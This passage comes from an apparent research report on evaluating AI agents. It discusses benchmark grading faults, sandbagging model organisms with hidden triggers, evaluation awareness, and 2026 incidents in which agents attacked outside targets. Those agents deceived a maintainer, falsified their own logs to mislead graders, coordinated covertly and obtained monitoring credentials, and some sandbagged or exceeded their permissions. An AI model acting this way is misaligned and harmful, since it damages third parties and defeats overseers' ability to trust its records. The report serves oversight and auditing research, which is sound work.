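Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent gets a task right in 8 of 10 attempts and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts and C(8, 5) = 56 ways to choose five successes, so the task contributes 56/252, or about 0.22. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. That method gives estimates that are too high on average because the observed rate is uncertain.

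Kirgis and colleagues applied this measure to 13 models, with k = 5. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the 25 faulty tasks. They conclude that the benchmark had "under-elicited" the agents by nearly half.

Agents averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained, so they must have averaged 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6% on the 25 that were removed. Removing 25 tasks that agents almost never pass will nearly double the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The search also began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, especially those where stronger agents did relatively worse. The doubling therefore follows largely from the choice of tasks, and evidence that the old score was misleading has to come from the faults themselves.

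That evidence is fairly good. In their manual check, Kirgis and colleagues found nine answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight sets of ambiguous instructions, and eight errors in the database, tools or grading. In one task, the grader rejected correct actions because of a data type mismatch. In another, the seat upgrade tool changed the price but not the cabin. Several answer keys required a cancellation that the policy prohibited, so an agent that followed its instructions failed.

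A separate team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (Cohen's kappa of 0.64). If the evaluator removes only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged, the score rises to about 34% instead of 40%, assuming those tasks also averaged 1.6%. The size of the correction therefore depends on judgements that reasonable people disagree about.

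AI judges flagged even more tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that people had confirmed but also flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 others. An evaluator who removed everything the judges flagged would have discarded tasks that were merely hard.

The faults in τ-Bench are mostly grading errors rather than failures to elicit what agents can do. A better scaffold can't help an agent legitimately pass a task whose answer key is wrong. The 40.0% figure also isn't the agents' true score on the original 50 tasks, because nobody has a valid measurement for the other half. An evaluator would have to repair those tasks and rerun the agents, or regrade the existing logs where only the grading was wrong.

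### Telling causes of failure apart

Low scores have many other causes. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the original CORE-Bench, the grader allowed too little variation in numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. UK AISI found that refusals had lowered its estimates of models' cybersecurity abilities. Some agents ended the test abruptly, while others stopped working on the task without explanation.

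A log scanner can detect several of these causes, but an evaluator usually needs a further experiment to show that a particular one changed the result.

| Explanation | What a probe can find | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent declines or avoids the task | Change the instructions, or train the refusal away |
| Missing tool | An error such as "command not found" | Install the tool and run the task again |
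| Exhausted budget | The run ends at a limit while the agent is making progress | Raise the limit |
| Faulty grader | A correct submission with a failing grade | Correct the answer key and regrade |
| Inability | Mistakes in reasoning that recur in many setups | Vary the setup widely; the result is never conclusive |
| Sandbagging | Often the same mistakes as inability | Train the model on correct examples |

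A faulty grader is the easiest case because nobody has to rerun the agent. Cases where the agent runs out of budget can be nearly as clear. In one CORE-Bench run, Opus 4.6 fixed a software fault and calculated the correct value, but the time limit expired before the harness collected the answer.

Failures that involve missing software are harder to interpret. In another task, Opus 4.5 could not load a package it needed while working in CORE-Agent, so it used a simplified calculation and got the wrong value. With Claude Code, a different package would not install, and the agent again replaced part of the original method and failed. With OpenCode, the same model worked through the version conflicts one by one, ran the original analysis and passed. The model was able to repair the environment, and it failed in the other two cases because it gave up on doing so too soon. Given only the two failures,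 a scanner might reasonably attribute them to the environment.

Nadgir and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 56 such failures by cause. In 18 the agent calculated the wrong quantity, in 14 it ran out of time while repeatedly trying to fix errors, and in 7 it gave up. Each label describes what happened in the run and is compatible with more than one explanation. An agent that gives up may be unable to continue, may be avoiding the task, or may be failing on purpose.

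### Models that researchers trained to hide their ability

To test whether anyone can detect deliberate failure, researchers need models whose true ability they know. One example is a *password-locked model*, which developers train to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret string. They can then measure its true ability on those tasks by including the string.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password, sometimes even when the demonstrations came from a narrower subject area than the test. Reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to judge the model's answers, often worked too, but less reliably.

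Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made detection harder by setting two teams against each other. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

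One sandbagging model, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that imitated a much smaller Llama model on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on security tasks that required tools. Its "password" was the indentation of the tool descriptions. Oak showed its full ability when they were indented by two spaces and hid it when they were indented by the usual four.

After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for use. One of the harmless models, Yew, was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger than it was, the blue team expected it to perform better and mistook its ordinary errors for sabotage. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, with training allowed, the blue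 team recognized that Cedar was not harmless but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

| Method | Result on sandbagging models | Result on harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the logs | Missed Cedar; found some suspicious behaviour in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Small gain for Oak, little for Cedar | Sometimes larger gains than for Cedar |
| Activation probes for deception | High scores for Cedar; no useful signal for Oak | False alarms, partly because of double negatives |
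| Training on one correct example of the task | Recovered the hidden ability of both | Sometimes raised scores too |
| Training on examples of other tasks | Helped with Cedar's broad sandbagging, not Oak's narrow kind | Raised the small Llama model's score too |
| Training against refusals | No gain | Not a useful comparison |

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the mistakes of a real, weaker model, so the logs contained no evidence of bad intent for a judge to find. The activation probes did respond to Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The team had some reason for this, since the probes also responded to harmless habits and there was no clean way to correct for that.

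The blue team's most successful method was to train the model repeatedly on one example of Claude Opus solving a task and keep the version that improved the most. This always restored at least Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's security tasks, but a test after the game showed it would have worked there too.

Training can remove sandbagging, but the gain in score doesn't show how much a model was hiding, or whether it was hiding anything. Oak's score rose by 35 points after training, although the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points came from something else, such as learning the format or the task. The harmless model Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the winning game.

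This may not matter much for a decision about a dangerous ability. If a model can carry out an attack after training on one example, the evaluator has learned something important, whatever the reason the model failed earlier. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution. But they tested only ten models in two games, with one blue team, and they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves to underperform.

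### Newer attempts to hide and detect ability

Training on demonstrations also requires a person or model that can perform the task. That is easy to find when a stronger model is available, as it was for the blue team, but not when the model under test is the strongest in the world. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model produces the answers itself, but it can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes shows. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a success to reward.

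A model could exploit this by never trying the successful approach. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes reasoning models that researchers trained to do that, and they resisted attempts to draw out their ability with reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that such resistance is possible, but it doesn't show that a model would develop it without special training.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to recognise patients who fake memory problems. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so such a low score suggests that the person knows the answers and avoids them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding correct answers. The test also can't catch a model that hides its ability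 by guessing.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a different comparison, which doesn't require knowing the model's true ability. The model answers questions with and without a warning that a high score will lead the developers to remove some of its abilities. A lower score with the warning is evidence of sandbagging. But a model that already underperforms without the warning might show no difference.

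Other methods read or change the model's internal state. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), earlier studies found that activation probes for sandbagging and deception vary from model to model and don't transfer well between types of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) changes the model's internal state to recover hidden abilities. The paper acknowledges that anyone with enough access to do this can also train the model on correct examples, which already works.

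Evidence about real models is more limited. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. Reviewing written reasoning is useful if a model has to reason in writing before it can sandbag. It would not have helped with Cedar, which underperformed out of habit and had no plan to write down. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) criticises the usual practice of testing a detector on a single sandbagging model, since success there doesn't show that the detector will work when other models adapt to it.

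### Models that recognise a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell when someone is testing it, and many models can tell. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use in at least some layers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that recognising a test could distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it realises its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

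The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. But in a third, on open-weight reasoning models, such remarks had little or no effect on the models' answers.

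Asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering, because it may work this out only when asked. Researchers can use an activation probe to look for recognition during the answer, but they still have to change the signal it decodes to find out whether that signal affects the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that did this with a model trained to behave differently in tests. After the researchers adjusted its activations, the model behaved in a test as it did with real users.

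The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. This was reasonable, because a model that behaves well when it knows it is being tested may not do so elsewhere. Recognition is less of a problem for a test of ability, because a model that succeeds without cheating has shown it can do the task, even if it knew about the test.

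## Incident reports: which instruments noticed, and which records could be trusted

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew roughly which behaviour their instruments had to detect. In July 2026, agents in two cybersecurity evaluations, one at UK AISI and one at OpenAI, attacked real people and companies. Neither organisation had expected this. Their investigations give some idea of which instruments raise an alarm when an agent does something unexpected, how late the alarm comes, and how far anyone can trust the records afterwards.

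### An alarm from general network monitoring

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated computer networks. To measure the models' full ability, the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

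The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the code proposal. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the next hours and days, they searched the full set of runs with log scanners and manual review, and found the other actions.

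The alert came from a general security tool, not a probe built for the evaluation. The tool reacted to an unusual kind of connection, so it might have missed the same attack over an ordinary connection, which the agents were allowed to use. The logs contained evidence of the attack from the start, and scanners and experts could evidently find it, but nobody was reading the logs while the agents worked. UK AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions outside the evaluation's scope.

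Someone outside the institute had also become suspicious before the run ended and publicly challenged the code proposal. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The edited page was misleading, so the agent's log was probably the better record in this case. Outside services may hold useful records too. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its rules. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which make a private machine reachable from the internet. Each provider could presumably confirm its part of the log.

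### Replaying the UK incident

At first, the institute could not tell whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. It later replayed the scenario with different information about the target and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said attacking would be harmful.

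The replays make it less likely that the model attacked only because it thought the target was part of a simulation. They don't rule this out, since the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. They also show that asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that someone was testing them, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

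Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the same incident at the end of August. That analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, followed in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Alerts before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's incident was much larger. On 7 July, it began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but many of them exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model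 that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signals. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May.

| Date | What raised the alarm | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and its message board; on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
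| 5 July | Monitoring reported trouble after the package store had failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual calls to the system that manages access rights | Responders began to stop the runs five and a half hours later |
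| 20 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI compared what they had found | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face server. It concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody knew then that the two were connected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one that OpenAI failed to act on. The tool worked and the responders found the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant it was.

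The attack was also fast. On 12 July, the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine. A scanner that reads logs the next morning would have been too late. On 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the agents might have been able to interfere with it.

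OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training runs and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI improved its detection methods with this incident in mind, and it doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms. The rule for pausing may matter more than the monitor, since in June staff had an alert and let the agents continue.

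### How investigators read 1,300 logs

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

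The investigators worked from about 1,300 logs with the agents' full written reasoning, and from a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Many of the logs contained millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a log of 2 million tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days.

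The investigators ran twelve log scanners over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with logs. For each section of a log, a model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The investigators themselves read messages and parts of logs, mostly ones the analysis agents had selected.

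This was probably the only feasible method in the time they had, but it produced many errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. A scanner that searched the whole collection for agents that considered warning a human returned 10 hits, of which only 3 to 6 were real, and none of those agents warned anyone.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but are not confident they would have noticed. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans therefore depends on its readings of the logs, which may have been too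 favorable to the agents. A model from another company would have been a useful check, even though models from different companies share some errors.

### Checking whether the logs were complete

The logs and the message board were partly independent, so the investigators could check one against the other. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the logs for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author for another 6.

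Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. With 99 successes in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to nearly 100%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over". The logs were also incomplete, because the agents' machines sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity, and some logs ended too early. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

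An earlier version of this check had led OpenAI to supply more logs. On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only 3 to an agent in those logs. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace 25%. It then supplied a larger collection, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers found the falsified entries only in this larger collection, after an earlier scan for deception had missed them.

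The check can't detect deleted messages, because it samples only those still on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw no attempt succeed, but they had no logs from 19 July, so they can't rule out later deletions.

The logs also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, then tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. These tests are concentrated in parts of a log with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. The order of events within a few minutes of each other is therefore uncertain, which matters when determining which agent had an idea first.

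### Falsified entries in the agents' own logs

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 logs (a little over 7%) contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the logged result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this one and were easy to recognise.

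The true number is probably higher, because the scanner missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew had falsified an entry, and a careful forgery would be hard to find. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none. They argue that a successful large forgery would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret strings. But they concluded from a paper on the benchmark that a model would read their logs to check how they had obtained the strings, and they wanted to mislead it. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated string and passed. At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed a clear interest in tampering with their logs. An evaluator who tells agents that a judge will read the log may therefore give them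 a reason to falsify it.

OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 falsified logs. OpenAI may be referring to other copies of the logs, or only to changes made after an entry was stored. Wijk and colleagues also found no successful changes to stored entries. The results were already false when the recording software stored them, so a hash chain would not have exposed them.

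An evaluator needs a second record that the agent can't change, and Hugging Face had one. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and it had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. These matches connected the two incidents without relying on anything the agents had written about themselves. But Hugging Face's records could show only what the agents did to its systems, not why they did it.

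### Inferring why the agents attacked

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues took 100 that had joined in the busiest hour and had a model label the motives in their written reasoning, allowing several per agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' logs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared machines or credentials | 66 |
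| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When required to assign each agent one main motive, the model classified about 60% as trying to learn about the grader and about 30% as trying to find solutions or logs. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. An agent would download the same private files for either purpose, so only the agents' written reasoning can distinguish the two accounts.

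The evidence favours the investigators' account, but less strongly than the 60% suggests. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they consider it hard to separate the two main motives for wanting another agent's log, which are to get a solution and to learn how the grader works. The sample also covers a single hour, when hundreds of agents were reading the same messages and may have repeated each other's reasons. The agents' reasoning is more credible as evidence because a scanner found no agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the grader.

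### Terms of access and redactions

OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators were asked to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves.

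OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also withheld some figures, including details about the number of agents and their budgets. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They say it did not, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment from OpenAI but did accept free computing.

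Critics object that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates, can cut the text and decides whether to invite the investigators again. The investigators partly concede this, writing that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. But OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days over three visits, supplied more logs when the first set proved inadequate, and raised the investigators' computing limit tenfold. Wijk and colleagues also published findings awkward for the company, such as the falsified logs.

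The terms probably limited which questions the report could address more than they distorted its findings. The report is fairly good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier, or whether its planned changes will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would want a full investigation to cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects such an investigation could take weeks or months.

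### Coordination that no single log reveals

A scanner that reads one run at a time can miss what a group of agents is doing. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with one coordinating agent, often through intermediaries. In each of those 9 agents' logs, the assignment appears only as a message from another agent.

Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the others. On 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. One agent warned the others on the message board that a shared experiment was probably the cause. The investigators did not confirm this, but anyone who read the seven logs separately could have mistaken the stops for unrelated crashes.

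In a smaller example from the UK incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. A scanner might flag each of these runs for a different reason without showing that one run had influenced the next.

A monitor on the shared package store might have detected the coordination sooner. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A monitor could count how many supposedly isolated agents write to the same place without judging their intentions. However, an evaluator would need to know how agents normally use the store to set a sensible threshold.

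### Why these cases give no rates

In the UK runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of 43 (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02). But some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and the institute traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent. A configuration error had also led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. The percentages therefore describe only these runs, and another 43 runs of Mythos 5 could turn out very differently.

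In the OpenAI case, 96 of the logs the investigators collected (7%) were falsified. Almost all of the collected logs came from agents that had used the message board, so 7% is not the rate among all agents in the evaluation. If there were 20,000 agents and no others falsified anything, the rate would be about 0.5%. Nobody has published the exact number of agents or a search of the remaining logs. The agents also copied each other's methods, so the 96 logs reflect far fewer than 96 independent decisions to falsify a record.

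Causes are nearly as hard to establish. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This suggests that impossible tasks led agents to look for workarounds. However, agents also joined the board more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, and an agent stuck on an impossible task probably works longer and has more time to find the board. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies difficulty and budget independently.

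OpenAI has since built a test of how often agents attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI gives only the ratio, so the fall could have been from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not warned of the misconduct in three earlier incidents with Claude models. It has added a security task with no permitted solution to its tests. Evaluators can repeat the task in separate environments to measure how often a model breaks the rules.

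## How probe results are used in audits

Repeated tests measure how often an agent broke the rules in those tests. Customers and regulators usually want to know whether a broader claim is true, such as that the agent stays within its permissions. An *audit* checks such a claim against evidence, and the auditor should not be responsible for the system. Probe results can be part of that evidence, but a verdict of "no violations found" is weak support without further detail.

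### What an auditor needs besides the verdict

An auditor first needs an exact claim to test, such as "the agent placed no order above €500 without approval in September". The claim that an agent "is safe" is too vague to test.

Two versions of a rubric can give different counts for the same logs, so the auditor also needs to know which rubric version, judge model and prompt produced each verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators record every change to a rubric, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which gives the auditor the judge model's error rates. The guidance doesn't formally cover agents, but the Network notes that many of its practices apply to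 them.

Auditors can easily overlook how much of an agent's activity the evaluator scanned. If the evaluator scanned only the runs that finished, or only the agent's messages and not its tool calls, finding no problems there is no evidence about the rest. The auditor also needs proof that the logs are complete, which requires a second record that neither the agent nor its scaffold can change.

Finally, the auditor has to choose some of the logs and read them, because a company's own selection can leave out most of the relevant runs, as OpenAI's first selection did in the Hugging Face investigation.

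### One claim, from raw log to finding

Suppose a company says that its purchasing agent does not exceed its permissions. The agent may read supplier files, draft orders and place orders of up to €500. A person has to approve larger orders. An auditor examines the agent's runs from September. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the claim into a rule: no action outside the written permission list | Version 2 of the list | The list matches what the company meant to allow |
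| Count the runs in the scheduler, the program that starts the agent | 3,060 runs | Nobody started the agent by another route |
| Match each run to its log | 40 runs have no log | The other logs carry the right run numbers |
| Compare the logs with the purchasing database and a network monitor | 20 logs lack a connection that the monitor recorded; 3,000 match | Every effect of the agent leaves a trace in one of these two systems |
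| Have a judge read the 3,000 matching logs | 45 flags | The judge catches 80% of real breaches |
| Have people review the flags | No breach | The reviewers apply the list correctly |
| Draw a conclusion about the agent | It exceeds its permissions in at most 0.125% of runs, with 95% confidence | The runs are independent, and later runs will resemble them |

The first assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If the agent needs paper that costs €900, it might place two orders of €450. A program that checks each order separately would pass both, so the rubric has to specify whether splitting an order is a breach. If the agent places the two orders in separate runs, a judge that reads one log at a time can't detect the split.

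The company may also confuse what the agent is able to do with what it is allowed to do. If the agent finds a manager's password and approves its own order, the purchasing system records the approval as valid, so the auditor has to check who gave an approval as well as whether one exists. Agents in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials in much the same way.

The auditor can't estimate the 80% in the fifth row from September's logs if they contain no known breaches. Instead, the auditor could have someone carry out 50 different breaches in a copy of the system and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 40, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Staged breaches are probably easier to detect than breaches by an agent that hides what it does, so the true recall could be lower.

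The auditor could defend a finding that no breach of the permission list was confirmed in 3,000 of September's 3,060 runs. The finding would also state that the judge used to screen those runs had caught 80% of staged breaches, and that the auditor could not check the other 60 runs. The company's claim is much stronger because it covers every run, including future ones.

### How many clean runs are enough

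By the same calculation as for a scanner's unflagged logs, if n independent runs contain no breach, the 95% upper bound on the share p of runs in which the agent exceeds its permissions is about 3/n. A judge with recall R finds a breach in only a share pR of the runs, so the bound rises to

p ≈ 3/(nR)

For the purchasing agent, the bound is 3/(3,000 × 0.8) = 0.125%, or 1 run in 800. With the lowest plausible recall, 67%, the bound is about 0.15%. The table shows how many clean runs an auditor needs for various bounds. The last column uses the recall of TASCopilot's citation judge.

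| Upper bound on the breach rate | Recall 100% | Recall 80% | Recall 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 65,000 |

Repeating the same task helps less than running the same number of independent tasks. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 kinds of order, and the agent always handles each kind the same way, the auditor has only 30 independent observations. The bound is then about 10% instead of 0.1%, even with perfect recall.

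A single confirmed breach refutes the claim that the agent never exceeds its permissions. It also raises the upper bound on the breach rate from 3/(nR) to about 4.7/(nR), so an agent with one breach in 3,000 runs may still be acceptable if the breach was harmless.

These bounds describe how the agent is likely to behave in similar runs. The September runs themselves need a different calculation. If the 3,000 matching logs contain b breaches, a judge with recall R misses all of them with probability (1 − R)ᵇ, assuming its misses are independent. With a recall of 80%, this is 20% for one breach and 4% for two, so the auditor can be 95% confident that these logs contain at most one. But all 60 unchecked runs could also contain breaches, which would bring the total to 61 out of 3,060 runs, or about 2%. The company would therefore learn far more by explaining those 60 runs than by buying a better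 judge.

### METR's questions to developers

Auditors make some assumptions about how a developer trained a model that they can't confirm from logs of the agent's runs. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore gave OpenAI an *assurance checklist*. METR's public report leaves out the checklist's exact wording. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation on METR's behalf, wrote that none of the redactions affected the evaluation's conclusions. Readers know that OpenAI's answers reassured METR, but they can't judge whether METR asked the right questions.

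A company's answer is testimony rather than measurement, but it has some value because it commits the company to a definite statement that employees or later documents can contradict. METR has continued to collect such answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire. It also gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the full written reasoning.

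The questionnaire came from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which assessed companies rather than a single model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff use agents. METR combined this with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, and incidents from public reports and the companies themselves. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

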